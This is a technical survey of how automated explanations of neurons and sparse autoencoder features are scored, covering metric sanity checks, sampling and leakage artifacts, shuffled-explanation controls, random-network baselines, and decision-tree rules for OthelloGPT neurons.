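Huang and colleagues made this argument about the original simulation scores, which used five top and five random excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it. So the explanation will almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001", which is half of what it covers.

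A researcher can get a fair estimate from a small sample by weighting the results. Suppose a cheap model correctly identifies the 200 of the 10,000 inputs that fit the broad explanation, and raters label 50 of those and 50 of the other 9,800. Each label then stands for 4 inputs in the first group and 196 in the second. The roughly 25 hits and 25 false positives in the first group scale up to about 100 of each, and the correlation is about 0.70.

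Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) refined this idea for image classifiers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They mostly choose images for which the activation and a cheap model's guess are both far from average, then weight each result to correct for choosing those images more often. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error. Labelling the whole dataset for one explanation, with three raters per image, would have cost about $600.

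Raters make mistakes, and these matter more when a concept is rare. The paper measured an error rate of about 13%. At that rate, a single rater labelling 10,000 inputs for a concept present in 100 of them would correctly mark 87 and wrongly mark 1,287. A majority vote among three raters is also unreliable. If the concept appears in 1% of images and two of three raters say it is present, Bayes' rule gives only about a 6% probability that they are right. If all three say so, the probability rises to 75%. By scoring with these probabilities instead of majority votes, the team needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

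### Two checks on the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics are reliable by starting with a suitable explanation for each neuron and making it worse. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the inputs the explanation picked out, which produces the narrow explanation in the table above. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until it picked out twice as many, which produces the broad one. A reliable metric should give both a lower score than the original.

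They tried 18 metrics on idealised neurons with many different firing rates, and on real units from vision and language models. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for a "yes" prediction varies
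- F1
- intersection over union

Two others were borderline, and the remaining eleven failed.

Recall and precision failed for the reason shown in the table. Most of the other failures came from neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on 4 of 10,000 inputs, doubling a perfect explanation to cover 8 inputs lowers accuracy by only 0.0004, because the 9,992 inputs with no real or predicted firing dominate the result. AUC, the chance that a firing input gets a higher prediction than a non-firing one (ties count as half), falls by about 0.0002. Neither drop is large enough to count. F1 still falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71, much as they would if the neuron fired 25 times as often. On neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

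The same checks confirmed the problem with sampling inputs. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons when it was computed over all inputs, but for only 60% when it was computed over 25 top and 25 random inputs.

Passing shows only that a metric responds to these two errors, so the team also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as one in a classifier's final layer that signals "dog". With each metric, they scored every neuron against every label in a list and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones. A metric gets 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

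| Metric | Average ranking score |
|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 or intersection over union | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 0.66 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.09 |

Changing the sample alone lowered correlation's score by 0.22. F1 and intersection over union probably did worse than correlation because they rely on a firing threshold, which discards how strongly the neuron fires, and no threshold suits every neuron. Precision came close to F1 despite failing a sanity check, perhaps because few of the wrong labels were narrower versions of the right one. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change its cosine similarity considerably, a weakness not reflected in this ranking. Correlation over all inputs, or over a properly weighted sample, is the safest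 single choice. Precision and recall are worth reporting beside it, because you can't tell from a low correlation whether the explanation is too broad or too narrow.

### An audit of high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons soon after their release. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

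The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Randomly paired explanations and neurons had an F1 of zero, so the explanations contained real information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and one labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

These tests counted any activation above zero as firing, while a simulation score depends mostly on strong activations, so the explanations might have scored better with a different threshold. Huang and colleagues partly tested this by fitting a linear probe, which for a single neuron means choosing a better threshold. F1 rose only to 0.60. Combining 16 neurons with similar explanations raised it to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so little of that gain came from the explanations. The precision figure also weights each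 listed phrase equally, so an explanation loses as much for failing on "magenta" as for failing on "red", though "red" is far more common in ordinary text.

Among the 300, F1 and the original simulation score had a correlation of −0.1, so differences between simulation scores above 0.8 didn't help predict which explanations would do better in the audit. The scores may still be useful across all neurons, because the sample covered only this top range, and a correlation that holds from 0 to 1 can disappear between 0.8 and 1.

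### What newer methods score

Researchers still use simulation scoring. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neurons of three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. It splits a rough description into separate meanings, between two and six per neuron on average, and writes an explanation for each. It then rewrites the explanations over up to five rounds, keeping the one with the highest simulation score. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the layer, and the rewriting contributed 0.05 to 0.10 of that.

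These figures are much higher than those for GPT-2, but they aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, used examples from text that strongly activates those neurons, and gave each neuron several explanations. Each round of rewriting also tries eight candidates, so some of the gain may be luck if the final scores come from the same excerpts that guided the rewriting.

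Other methods test an explanation by generating inputs from it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain sparse autoencoder features. To test each explanation, they had a second model write texts that fit it and checked whether the feature activated. For one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, the trained model's explanations scored 46% on this test. Explanations by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, taken from the public platform Neuronpedia, scored 39% and 40%. For one feature, Neuronpedia's default label mentioned coding and web development, and a text written from it produced no activation. The new explanation named the Dart programming language and its core library. A text written from this explanation produced an activation of 135.5, above the feature's highest recorded activation of 80.6.

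This is good evidence that Dart activates the feature, but it doesn't show that only Dart does. Their training ranks candidate explanations by the highest activation among the generated texts. If a feature responds to three unrelated things, an explanation that names only the strongest trigger can rank first. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated inputs generally favour explanations that are too specific, and suggest combining them with a measure of recall on existing data, as Huang and colleagues did.

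The same explanations can score well on one metric and poorly on another. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers, using a language model to propose labels for a neuron and an image generator to test them. It reports an average AUC of 0.95, where AUC is the chance that the neuron activates more on a generated image of the concept than on a control image. It also reports the correlation between activations and a second model's estimate of how well each image matches the label, which averaged only 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the classifier. Some of the gap may come from noise in those estimates, which would lower the correlation even for a correct label. But the choice of metric can also change which method scores higher. For one classifier trained on photographs of places, LINE beat an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, on AUC (0.94 to 0.84) but lost on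 correlation (0.036 to 0.057).

A more demanding test adds inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions of features and test each other's. The testing model is given a description and an excerpt and predicts whether the feature fires. The set for each feature contains up to 50 excerpts that activate it, ranging from weakly to strongly, and 50 random ones that don't. A harder set uses excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. For a feature that responds to Wednesdays, such an excerpt might mention Thursday, which random excerpts seldom would.

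The score in that paper is also an AUC, which on a balanced set is little guide to precision in ordinary text. Suppose a tester marks 95% of active excerpts and 5% of inactive ones as active. On 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts, its precision is 95%. If the feature is active on 100 of 10,000 excerpts, the tester correctly marks 95 and wrongly marks 495, so precision falls to 16%. Someone who plans to use the explanation to search ordinary conversations needs the second figure.

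Researchers often average the scores of thousands of features to judge a whole sparse autoencoder. Zhang and Wang object that this gives a feature that contributes almost nothing the same weight as one that dominates. In the autoencoders they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically supplied about 8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret than the rest, so a plain average makes an autoencoder look easier to understand than it is. Zhang and Wang propose giving more weight to features that supply a larger share of the activation.

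All these scores assume that the predictions come from the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies cues in how test items are built that can reveal the answer even without the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* traces most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

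## Checking that the score depends on the explanation

An explanation's score also depends on the test excerpts, how researchers prepared them, and which model made the predictions. Any of these can raise or lower the score while the explanation stays the same. Researchers can usually detect this by changing one thing and repeating the test.

### Scoring the same feature again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's score moves when only the procedure changes. It covers roughly 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four metrics, one of which is the simulation score. In detection, a model reads the explanation and picks out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt carry marks, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Purity measures whether the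 feature activates more strongly on excerpts that fit the explanation than on those that don't. The team varied four things, one at a time:

- the corpus (two general web collections called the Pile and C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the draw (five random sets of ten excerpts, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases)

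For each new corpus or draw, the explainer wrote a new explanation. The team summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score changes between repetitions. If this variance is 0.01 and the variance between features is 0.03, the ICC is 0.75. The paper counts that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ more than scores of different features do.

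| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The score changed a great deal with the excerpts but barely with the wording of the explanation. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking whether the explanations agreed would not have revealed the variation in simulation scores.

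A low ICC between corpora is harder to interpret, because the feature may be specialised. A feature that responds to legal language, for example, will have little to respond to in computer code. The researchers make this point, but they also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are similar enough that specialisation is unlikely to explain it.

The average score can stay steady while the scores of individual features change. Across the four corpora, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on the next. The average is 0.6 both times, but the first feature has gone from best to worst. Among the real features, the ten with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would. With 239 features, two random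 lists of ten share 10 × 10 / 239, or about 0.4 of a feature on average. Someone who picked the ten "best explained" features to monitor would probably have picked an almost entirely different ten after a redraw.

The average simulation score also varied between draws. The five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. There is no obvious reason for two unrelated models to match so closely, so something about how each draw was put together, perhaps the order of the excerpts, may have shifted all the scores at once. This would lower the ICC without changing the ranking, so it can't explain the changes in the top tens. The simulator also predicts one number per text, whereas the original method predicts one for every token. The experiments used a single scoring model and one layer of each network, so the exact values may not apply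 to other pipelines.

### Clues in the test items

A score can be stable and still have little to do with the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five decoys that don't. The paper uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating excerpts accepted and the share of decoys rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens scored 0.969.

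The clue comes from how the code places the marks. In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. A decoy has no active tokens, so the code marks random ones. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating excerpts, rounded up. This count includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so decoys get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating excerpts.

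Suppose the activations in an excerpt are 0, 2, 10, 1 and 0. Three tokens are active, but only one reaches the cut-off of 3, so the excerpt gets one mark. If the other activating excerpts are similar, every decoy gets three marks. Someone who answers "no" whenever they see three marks will be right every time without knowing what the feature is supposed to detect.

The rule gets some help from being told how many marks the decoys carry. A version that instead assumes the largest number in each test belongs to the decoys scored 0.905. On 500 further features, this version scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. Its advantage was uncertain on a much smaller set of features from another model, Gemma-2-2B.

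Simulation data contain other clues to a neuron's activations. Neuronpedia's excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91% of activating excerpts peak on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73. In the data OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's five top-activating excerpts come first in the file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4's input didn't include this order, so it couldn't have raised the simulations' score, but the comparison shows how much correlation comes just from knowing which excerpts activate a neuron.

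The paper separates that part of the correlation from the part that comes from picking the right tokens:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' values, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations due to differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If η and η̂ are both 0.6, r_w is 0.5 and r_b is 0.9, then r is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. Half the score comes from predicting differences between excerpts and half from predicting differences between tokens within an excerpt.

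A scorer doesn't necessarily use a clue just because the data contains one. When the researcher gave each decoy the marks of an activating excerpt, the counting rule dropped to chance, but Llama-3.1-70B's score changed by only 0.001, so that model had apparently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different clue. It accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked, though those excerpts may be harder to judge. Clues are a greater danger when someone trains a scorer on such data. A small model trained without any explanations reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them.

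These results cast doubt on how high the scores are, but they don't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. For 49 features, one scorer's results on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its results on text without the position clue, and a test planned in advance found no evidence that the clue had reordered the features. However, when the researcher planted a position clue, scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so it is unknown whether the test would have detected a real reordering. The changes between random draws are a separate reason to distrust a ranking of individual features.

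### Testing with the wrong explanation

The most direct check is to give the scorer another neuron's explanation and leave everything else the same. If the score barely falls, the explanation wasn't contributing much.

For the 49 features, the researcher cut 64-token windows from web text at random positions, so that a peak could fall anywhere. Half of the windows contained activations and half were random. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, predicted the activation of each token. On these windows, the score clearly depended on the explanations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 when Jev was given the real explanations and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Predicting a peak at the same position in every window gave at most 0.015, even with the best position chosen afterwards.

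The shuffled control also helps interpret low scores. The open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 on the same windows with the same explanations, and 0.019 when the explanations were shuffled. Both models used the explanations, but Llama benefited much less from them. Anyone who had tested only Llama might have blamed the explanations for its low score. Longer excerpts also lowered the score. Jev averaged 0.47 with 17 tokens and 0.39 with 64 on randomly positioned windows for 43 of the features. A low score is therefore weak evidence against an explanation until someone has tried a stronger simulator and a different excerpt length.

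A random swap is an easy test to pass, because the wrong explanation is usually about an unrelated subject. If a neuron responds only to capital cities, the explanation "city names" is too broad, but it will still easily outscore "cooking instructions". Swapping in the explanation of a similar neuron tests whether the details are right as well as the general topic.

### What the simulator already knows

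A simulator might also score well by guessing the answer from its own knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this for whole classifiers, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A language model had to predict the classifier's output on new texts, with or without an explanation of how the classifier works.

The classifier had labelled half of the test texts correctly and half wrongly, so always giving the correct label would match its output 50% of the time. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, simulators matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same texts may mislead both models. Adding explanations usually improved the match only a little. Poché and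 colleagues don't conclude that simulators ignored the explanations, since they helped more where the task was hard.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" created a different problem. The highest-scoring "explanation" just named the predicted class. For a text classified as describing a surgeon, the explanation was "surgeon". The simulator could use this to identify Class_0, but it didn't explain how the classifier had reached its answer.

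The first problem is probably much smaller for neurons. A language model can distinguish a positive review from a negative one without an explanation, but it can't work out from the text alone which of thousands of neurons it is supposed to simulate. If prior knowledge were enough, shuffled explanations would still score well. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev's correlation fell from 0.197 to 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled. The second problem can affect neurons more directly, because an explanation could score well by repeating phrases from the test excerpts and so giving away the answers.

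### The same test on an untrained network

Even a score that depends on the explanation may not show that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations. In many cases, explanations for the random networks scored about as well in fuzzing and detection as those for the trained ones. The gap was wider in smaller models, and earlier work on single-layer models had found a clear difference.

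The random networks still gave each word a consistent list of numbers, which an autoencoder could pick out. In all its top examples, one feature activated on the word "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches or running shoes. An explanation that names the word predicts such a feature's activations well, so it deserves its high score. When the researchers instead gave a trained network a new random list of numbers each time a word appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

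To tell simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that activates only on "papers" has an H of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an H of 3. In the trained networks, H generally rose in later layers, and some features had both a high H and a high score. The features of the random networks stayed close to single words. The researchers therefore reject the conclusion that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one. The average score just doesn't show the difference.

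Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed these parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

Someone who only wants to know when a feature fires can accept a good explanation even if the network is untrained. The control matters when they want to claim that the feature is a concept the network learned.

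### Four checks, in order

1. Repeat the draw. Keep the explanation fixed, score it on at least five new sets of excerpts, and report the average and the spread. The five simulation scores of the algebra feature average 0.26 with a standard error of 0.16, so they say little about how good its explanation is. If one draw has a positive ICC, and the errors of different draws are independent, the average of m draws has a reliability of m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC). With detection's ICC of 0.18 on Pythia, it takes 5 draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. If the ICC is zero or negative, change the metric or the procedure before collecting more draws.

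2. Shuffle the explanations. Score the neuron with the explanations of 19 randomly chosen other neurons. If the explanation made no difference, the real one would come first only one time in 20. Then try the explanation of the most similar neuron available.

3. Find the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. On exactly the same items, try predicting from the number of marks, the position of a token and the order of the excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best such rule and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. If a rule does well, cut the excerpts at random positions, give decoys the same pattern of marks as activating excerpts, and report the correlation within excerpts separately.

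4. Confirm the result on held-out inputs. Use excerpts that played no part in writing the explanation or in choosing between versions of it. Check the software too, because the same paper found an overlap between explanation and test examples in delphi, EleutherAI's scoring code. Leave this check until last, since anyone who revises the explanation after seeing the result will need new excerpts to test it again.

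## Fitting a compact rule to a neuron

Unlike a phrase, a compact rule gives predictions that a computer can work out directly. OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal Othello moves, is a good place to look for such rules because they can be built from the game's exact concepts.

### The game and the model

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In the notation used for OthelloGPT, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. If C3 is empty, D3 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of yours, you can play C3 and flip D3.

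Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of moves, each represented by one of 60 tokens, without the board or the rules. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

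The model keeps track of the board internally. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read the state of each square. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of the model's internal numbers. Probes trained to label squares "black", "white" or "empty" never exceeded about 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The probes could also detect which discs the last move had flipped. Later researchers used the "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels to write rules for single neurons.

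### A rule found by hand

L1N421 is neuron 421 in layer 1, counting layers from zero. Its rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. The discs are "theirs" because the turn has passed to the other player.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes how this rule was developed from a simpler version, based on a single game, in which any move to A4 turns the squares below it to "theirs". But a move to A4 can flip discs along the row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. In 13 of 50 games, at least one of B4 and C4 did not end up as "theirs". In six of those games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, at least one was "mine" and the neuron fired anyway. Requiring B4 and C4 to be occupied made the rule match the neuron's firing in all 50 games, but this change was based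 on the same games, so the match isn't an independent test.

The neuron therefore fired in 44 games, and in seven of them it was wrong about at least one of the two squares. Later layers corrected these mistakes. The proper Othello condition for flipping the column would describe the board better than this rule does, but it would be a less accurate description of the neuron because it would predict no firing in those seven games.

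A network might learn such a rough rule because a game lasts up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. Adding up many local rules that are usually right is a workable substitute. In the game that suggested the rule, L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in the model's representation of C4, and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation. The rule therefore explains between a fifth and a quarter of the change.

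When researchers looked for the same pattern shifted to other parts of the board, the rule no longer held. OthelloGPT doesn't seem to have one general procedure for flipping a column, so explaining L1N421 doesn't explain its counterparts for other squares, and each neuron needs its own examination. The researchers did this for patterns that make a move legal, and found 610 neurons that each detect a set of such patterns for one square with an F1 above 0.99, but they had to know which patterns to look for.

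### From a decision tree to a rule

Singh and colleagues automated the search. They described each board position with 320 yes-or-no features, five for each of the 64 squares. Three record whether the square is mine, theirs or empty, one records whether the last move was played there, and one records whether that move flipped the disc there.

They then trained a regression tree for each neuron, using positions from 6,000 games. A regression tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is D3 theirs?" The training algorithm chooses the question that best separates high activations from low ones, splits the positions into two groups, and repeats the process within each group. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree predicts the average activation of a leaf's training positions for every position that lands in it. Singh and colleagues allowed at most four questions on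 any path, so a tree could have up to 16 leaves. Each leaf had to contain at least 50 training positions, which makes it harder for the tree to fit a few unusual ones.

To turn a tree into a readable rule, they sorted its leaves into "on" and "off" with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that makes values within each group vary least. They joined the answers on the path to each "on" leaf with AND, then joined the resulting lists of conditions with OR. The software also simplifies the conditions. If a path contains "NOT E2 is theirs" and "NOT E2 is empty", E2 must be mine, so the software replaces both conditions with "E2 is mine". If a path contains "E2 is theirs" and "NOT E2 is empty", the second condition is redundant, so the software removes it.

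The rules also let researchers search for neurons by what they detect. For example, a researcher can enter "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", which describes a legal diagonal move on a board whose columns are numbered from zero. The software then lists the neurons whose rules are true when that pattern is present.

In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Replacing neurons with their trees and ablating the neurons both gave evidence that the model uses what the trees describe. Rules fit the neurons in layers 5 and 6, which help pick out legal moves, better than the neurons in earlier layers.

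Trees also did better than two simpler methods. One of these, the lasso, predicts an activation by adding up weighted features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A weighted sum represents AND poorly. Suppose a neuron fires at a fixed strength only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds half the time. The best weighted sum has an R² of 3/7, or 0.43, because it also predicts some activation when only two conditions hold. A tree with three questions has an R² of 1. This weakness of the lasso matters for Othello because a legal move requires at least three conditions (an empty square, an opponent's disc and one's own disc).

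RIPPER, the other method, learns AND rules for whether a neuron is on or off. Singh and colleagues compared it with trees trained for the same task, counting a neuron as "on" when its activation was more than a tenth of its maximum. RIPPER had lower F1 scores even though it can express the same kinds of rules, so the gap probably comes from how it searches for rules and shortens them. The trees also best matched a separate list of relevant squares, which the team worked out from each neuron's weights.

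### What each step loses

The readable rule is an approximation of the tree, and the tree is an approximation of the neuron. An invented example shows how to measure both losses. Suppose a neuron fires when a move to C3 would trap one or two discs in column 3. Over 1,000 positions, a tree with up to three questions per path divides its activations like this:

| Leaf | Positions | Real activations | Tree's prediction |
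|---|---|---|---|
| C3 is occupied | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 is empty, D3 is not theirs | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 is empty, D3 is theirs, E3 is mine | 100 | 5 on 50, 7 on 50 | 6 |
| C3 is empty, D3 is theirs, E3 is not mine | 100 | 5 on 40, 0 on 60 | 2 |

The average activation is 0.8, and the squared differences from it add up to 4,060. The tree's squared errors add up to 100 in the third leaf and 600 in the fourth. Its R² is therefore 1 − 700/4,060, or about 0.83, which leaves 17% of the variance unexplained. Most of the error comes from 40 positions in the fourth leaf where E3 is theirs and F3 is mine, so the move would trap two discs. No question in the tree separates these positions from the 60 where the neuron is inactive.

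Otsu's method puts the dividing line between 2 and 6, so only the third leaf is "on", and the readable rule is "C3 is empty AND D3 is theirs AND E3 is mine". The rule specifies when the neuron should fire but not how strongly. To compare it with the tree, we can assign it the two values that minimize its squared error: 6 when the rule is true and 0.22 (the average over all other positions) when it is false. The squared errors then add up to about 1,056, and R² falls to 0.74. Converting the tree into a rule loses another 9% of the variance because the rule no longer predicts 2 for the fourth leaf.

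If we only care whether the neuron fires, we can count hits instead. The neuron fires on 140 positions, and the rule picks out 100 of those and no other positions, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.83.

Adding questions to the tree can reduce its error. The loss from converting the tree to readable rules is easier to fix, because the researcher can print each leaf's average activation beside its conditions. The figure of 913 neurons describes the regression trees, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the readable rules retain.

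A rule can also be almost always right about whether a feature fires and still miss most of the variation in how strongly it fires. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a UCLA master's thesis, gives an example from a smaller Othello model. The rule for one feature is "at least 28 discs on the board AND fewer than three legal moves", and it has an F1 of 0.96. In one game, the feature's activation rose from 0.9 at step 27 to 11.0 at step 32, but the rule's output is the same at both steps, so it doesn't capture this roughly twelvefold increase.

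### What a longer rule buys

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation: within each leaf, the prediction is flat. Deeper trees have more and smaller pieces, so they can fit more closely.

In the example, a fourth question, "is F3 mine?", splits the fourth leaf into 50 positions with an average activation of 4 and 50 where the neuron is silent. The neuron is also silent in ten positions of the first group, because an empty E3 breaks the line. A fifth question, "is E3 empty?", separates them out. The path for the other 40 now includes "NOT E3 is mine" and "NOT E3 is empty", which together mean E3 is theirs, so its conditions simplify to "C3 is empty AND D3 is theirs AND E3 is theirs AND F3 is mine".

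| Most questions on a path | Leaves | R² of the tree | R² of the rule | F1 of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |

The fourth question raises the tree's R² by 0.10 and the fifth by 0.05. Each adds only one leaf here, but the number of leaves in a full tree doubles with every level, from 16 at depth 4 to 1,024 at depth 10. A rule with hundreds of clauses is too long for anyone to understand. Small leaves also tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, so the researcher has to measure the gain on positions the tree hasn't seen.

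A tree limited to four questions cannot fully check every Othello move. A move that traps *n* discs in a line depends on *n* + 2 squares: the empty one, the *n* opposing discs and the player's own disc at the end. Four questions are enough for two trapped discs but not for three, and a line can hold up to six. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss rules with five conditions, as well as neurons that depend on a continuous quantity.

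Instead of fixing the depth in advance, a researcher can charge for length. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) chooses the tree that minimises

loss + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. This resembles the criterion for explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use, which also subtracts complexity from fit. In the example, let the loss be the share of variance the tree misses, which is 0.172 with four leaves, 0.074 with five and 0.025 with six. At λ = 0.06, the totals are 0.412, 0.374 and 0.385, so the five-leaf tree wins. At λ = 0.02, the six-leaf tree wins, and at λ = 0.1 the four-leaf tree does. No calculation can supply the right λ, since it depends on how much accuracy the reader would give up for a shorter rule. But stating it lets others see the trade, and using the same λ for every neuron makes their rules comparable.

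A penalty on leaves also allows one long path where it is needed to describe the neuron, while a depth limit rules that path out even if it would add a lot of accuracy. People usually apply the penalty by growing a large tree and cutting it back. In scikit-learn, a higher penalty setting removes more branches, and scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* picks the setting by its score on validation data. The resulting rule may still be longer than necessary, because the algorithm picked each question without considering later ones. The method in *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* instead proves that no other tree has a lower total of error and leaf penalty.

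Proving that a tree is optimal may not make much practical difference. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) plots accuracy against the number of leaves for several classification algorithms. Optimal trees were more accurate for their size on training data, but the advantage sometimes became insignificant on test data. A similar plot for a neuron would show where extra leaves stop improving accuracy.

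### Flipping rules that failed a test

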